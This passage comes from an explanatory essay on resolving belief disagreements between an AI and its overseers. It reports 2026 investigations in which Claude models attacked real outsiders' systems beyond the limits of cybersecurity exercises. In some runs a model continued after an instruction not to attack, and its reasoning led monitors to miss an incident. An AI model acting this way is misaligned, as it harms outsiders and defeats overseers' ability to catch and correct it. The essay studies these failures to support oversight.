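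Chakraborti and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest that the person could negotiate a change to the robot's model instead. When nobody knows the truth, they add, the two sides may need to consider several possible models and narrow them down through dialogue. They also note that a robot free to suggest changes that conflict with its own model could deceive people. Requiring the changes to agree with the robot's model prevents such lies, but the robot can still pass on mistakes in its model without meaning to.

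One remedy is to run the search in both directions and treat the results as questions to investigate rather than corrections to accept. The two directions can give different answers, for example when the AI puts the spill rate at 1% and thinks the lift is broken, while the overseers put the rate at 3% and think the lift works.

| Spill rate | Lift | Fast route | Slow route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
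| 1% (AI) | broken (AI) | 8.9 | 5 | fast |
| 1% (AI) | works (overseers) | 8.9 | 8 | fast |
| 3% (overseers) | broken (AI) | 6.7 | 5 | fast |
| 3% (overseers) | works (overseers) | 6.7 | 8 | slow |

The AI can justify the fast route by convincing the overseers about either the spill rate or the lift. Either explanation is complete and monotonic, so the AI could explain the lift without mentioning the spill rate. The overseers can justify the slow route only by convincing the AI about both. Searching only for explanations that would convince the overseers could therefore miss the disagreement about the spill rate, which becomes important if the AI is wrong about the lift.

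A safer rule is to count a disagreement as relevant if switching it changes the choice under at least one combination of the others. By this rule, the spill rate and the lift are relevant and the lamp is not. Ten disagreements give 1,024 combinations, which is manageable when each requires only a quick calculation.

### Changing a belief to see whether the action changes

These calculations assume that the AI acts on its predictions. To test this, one can change a prediction, for example by showing the AI a record of fast trips, 5% of which ended in a spill, and then check both its stated spill rate and its route.

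| Stated spill rate | Route | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 5% | slow | The belief was driving the choice |
| Stays at 1% | fast | The AI ignored or explained away the evidence |
| Rises to 5% | fast | The choice depends on something else, such as different values or habit, or the stated belief is not the one the AI acts on |
| Stays at 1% | slow | The AI responded to the evidence but didn't report it |

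A useful control is a record of the same length that supports the AI's original estimate. Without a control, a change of route might be a reaction to the interruption.

Two investigations in 2026 used tests of this kind after AI models acted against real outsiders during cybersecurity exercises. In both cases, the disputed prediction was whether the people and systems outside the exercise were real.

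### Models that discounted signs of the real world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents involving Claude models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they broke into outsiders' systems. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

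To test the role of belief, Anthropic edited records of the incidents and let the models continue from chosen points. It analysed three of the incidents in depth, and the results differed for each model.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When evidence that the internet was real was added just before the model committed to a harmful plan, the share of continuations in which it said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the unauthorised action stayed at about 45%. A single line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

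This suggests that the model's stated doubts had little influence on its actions, but a clear enough fact could still change what it did. The model could also interpret the evidence. When separate copies saw each piece on its own, they judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps.

In one follow-up test, the model gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when asked why it was continuing. In the delivery example, a similar revision, from a 5% chance of harm to 1%, reverses the choice. If a probability falls when someone points out its consequences, it is poor evidence of what the AI predicts.

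The second model, an unreleased one used for research, behaved more as if its belief drove its actions. Near the end of the incident it had recognised a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the situation was simulated. Its handling of evidence was still biased towards continuing. But when the instructions offered a way to abandon the exercise without penalty, it always quit soon after finding that its original target had gone offline. Much of the danger therefore came from the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

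Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. The disagreement that mattered was therefore about permission, because the model's belief that the company was real needed no correction.

Habit may also explain some of the behaviour. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

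The edited records used in these tests can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and they include earlier harmful steps that the model may simply be continuing. Anthropic also relied on other AI models to classify the results, and its attempts to read the tested models' internal activity gave only weak evidence about what those models believed.

### When telling the model the truth did not stop it

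The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, investigated a separate incident from July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that this caused no real-world harm.

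In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the summary the model used as its memory of earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

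Whether the maintainer is real matters a great deal under the overseers' values. The model could answer this question correctly, but correcting its answer did not change its actions. The instruction to stop had a much larger effect, which suggests that the model's actions depended more on what the task permitted than on who would suffer. This fits Anthropic's findings for Opus 4.7, though such an instruction may also work for other reasons.

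The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5, but the tests differed in several ways. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, before the model had committed to the plan, while the institute changed a long summary when the attack was already under way. The weaker effect of older reminders could explain some of the difference, but neither investigation tested this directly.

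Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have also produced some errors suggesting that the maintainer was real. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either. The likely motive was to complete the task, but the evidence for this is indirect because they had no detailed information about the model's training.

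Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked under conditions in which, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. It may be like the robot facing a locked door, in which case a list of policies drawn only from its past behaviour would miss the danger.

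Newer Claude models attacked much less often, but they were also more likely to recognise the scenario as a test of alignment, so their lower attack rate is weak evidence of safety. Bad behaviour in a test can also be misleading if the model correctly believes that no real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such behaviour seriously, because models sometimes claim to be in a simulation when they are not.

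An AI's explanation can also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. This is model reconciliation with a false explanation. The explanation moved the monitors' model towards the AI's, which removed a dangerous disagreement without anyone establishing which model was right.

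### How a wrong model can sustain bad behaviour

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems can keep flattering, fabricating and deceiving because they learn from experience using models that cannot represent the truth. They call a set of possible models *misspecified* if, for some action, even the best-fitting model in the set differs from the real process.

Suppose the AI can represent only spill rates up to 1%, and the true rate is 5%. After 1,000 fast trips it has seen about 50 spills, but the closest rate it can represent is still 1%. The fast route therefore still looks better, so the AI keeps taking it. An action like this is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, meaning that it looks best under the available model that best fits the data it produces. More generally, a set of actions can sustain itself if each is the best response to some belief that could arise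 from data produced by actions in the set.

To find all the actions that could persist, one starts with every possible action and repeatedly removes those that no such belief would justify. An AI that learns from experience and eventually acts optimally on its beliefs will, in the long run, take only the actions that remain. Xu and colleagues conclude that an AI is guaranteed to be safe only if all the remaining actions are safe. They report that experiments on six families of language models matched the theory's predictions about when bad behaviour would persist.

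The theory gives a good reason not to assume that more experience will settle a disagreement. It is harder to show that misspecification causes any particular failure, because an AI can take an action for one reason even when a different belief would justify it. The theory also assumes that actions follow beliefs, which fits the unreleased research model better than Mythos 5, whose actions hardly changed when its stated belief did.

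A wrong belief can also persist without misspecification. An AI that thinks the lift is broken may never take the slow route, so it never finds out that the lift works. Data from the overseers' own trips would correct this error, but no amount of data would correct an AI that can't represent the true rate. If an AI's estimate stops changing while it is still far from what the data support, its model may be too limited.

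Xu and colleagues recommend designing what an AI can believe instead of relying on rewards and penalties. In the delivery example, the AI would be able to represent a 5% spill rate. Its choice would then change if it shared the overseers' values, but not if it valued a spill at 10.

### A triage procedure

The table gives a procedure for sorting disagreements. Steps marked as proposals follow from the arguments above but have no direct experimental support, and nobody has validated the procedure as a whole.

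| Step | Delivery example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the overseers' payoffs, the tolerance and the policies before comparing predictions | Payoffs of 8, 10 and −100; tolerance of 0.5; slow, fast and waiting until tomorrow | Proofs show that the verdict depends on the payoffs and policies |
| 2. List the disagreements as events that both sides could measure | Lamp, 50% against 90%; spill, 1% against 5% | Partial tests of methods for obtaining predictions |
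| 3. Switch each disagreement under every combination of the others, and record the largest loss | Lamp, 0; spill, 3.5 | Searches for relevant differences work on small planning problems; checking every combination is a proposal |
| 4. Repeat with options that might open or close | If the slow route closes: lamp, 0; spill, 3.9 | Proposal |
| 5. Change each of the AI's beliefs, including apparently irrelevant ones, and see whether its action changes | Show the AI evidence for a 5% spill rate, then for a 90% lamp rate | Used in both 2026 investigations, with results that depended on how the testers presented the evidence |
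| 6. Sort the disagreements and choose a response | See the next table | Proposal |

As before, the loss in the third and fourth steps is the larger of the two possible regrets. If the slow route closes, the fast route is better under the AI's model, and waiting, which is worth 5, is better under the overseers' model. Waiting loses 3.9 if the AI is right, and taking the fast route loses 0.5 if the overseers are right.

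The fifth step separates disagreements that evidence can settle from those that it can't. Possible results for the delivery example are as follows:

| Disagreement | Loss now | Loss if slow route closes | Does the AI's route follow its belief? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, 50% against 90% | 0 | 0 | No | Ignore |
| Lamp, 50% against 90% | 0 | 0 | Yes | Find out why, since the AI may have different values |
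| Spill, 2% against 5% | 0 | 2.8 | Yes | Allow for now; settle before the options change |
| Spill, 1% against 5% | 3.5 | 3.9 | Yes | Settle with evidence |
| Spill, 1% against 5% | 3.5 | 3.9 | No | Restrict the action; evidence about spills will not be enough |

When evidence can settle any of several disagreements, the value of information shows which to investigate first. Until the spill rate is settled, the robot should take the slow route, because wrongly taking it does less harm than wrongly taking the fast one. The overseers can enforce this choice without first persuading the AI.

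The fifth step gives better evidence for restricting the AI than for relaxing a restriction. If the AI keeps taking the fast route after stating a 5% spill rate, that is a reason to restrict it, even if the test was artificial. If it switches to the slow route, it may be responding to the evidence or only to signs that it is being tested. Before relaxing any restriction, the overseers should therefore repeat the test with the evidence placed earlier, with different wording, and in ordinary work where a mistake would do no harm.
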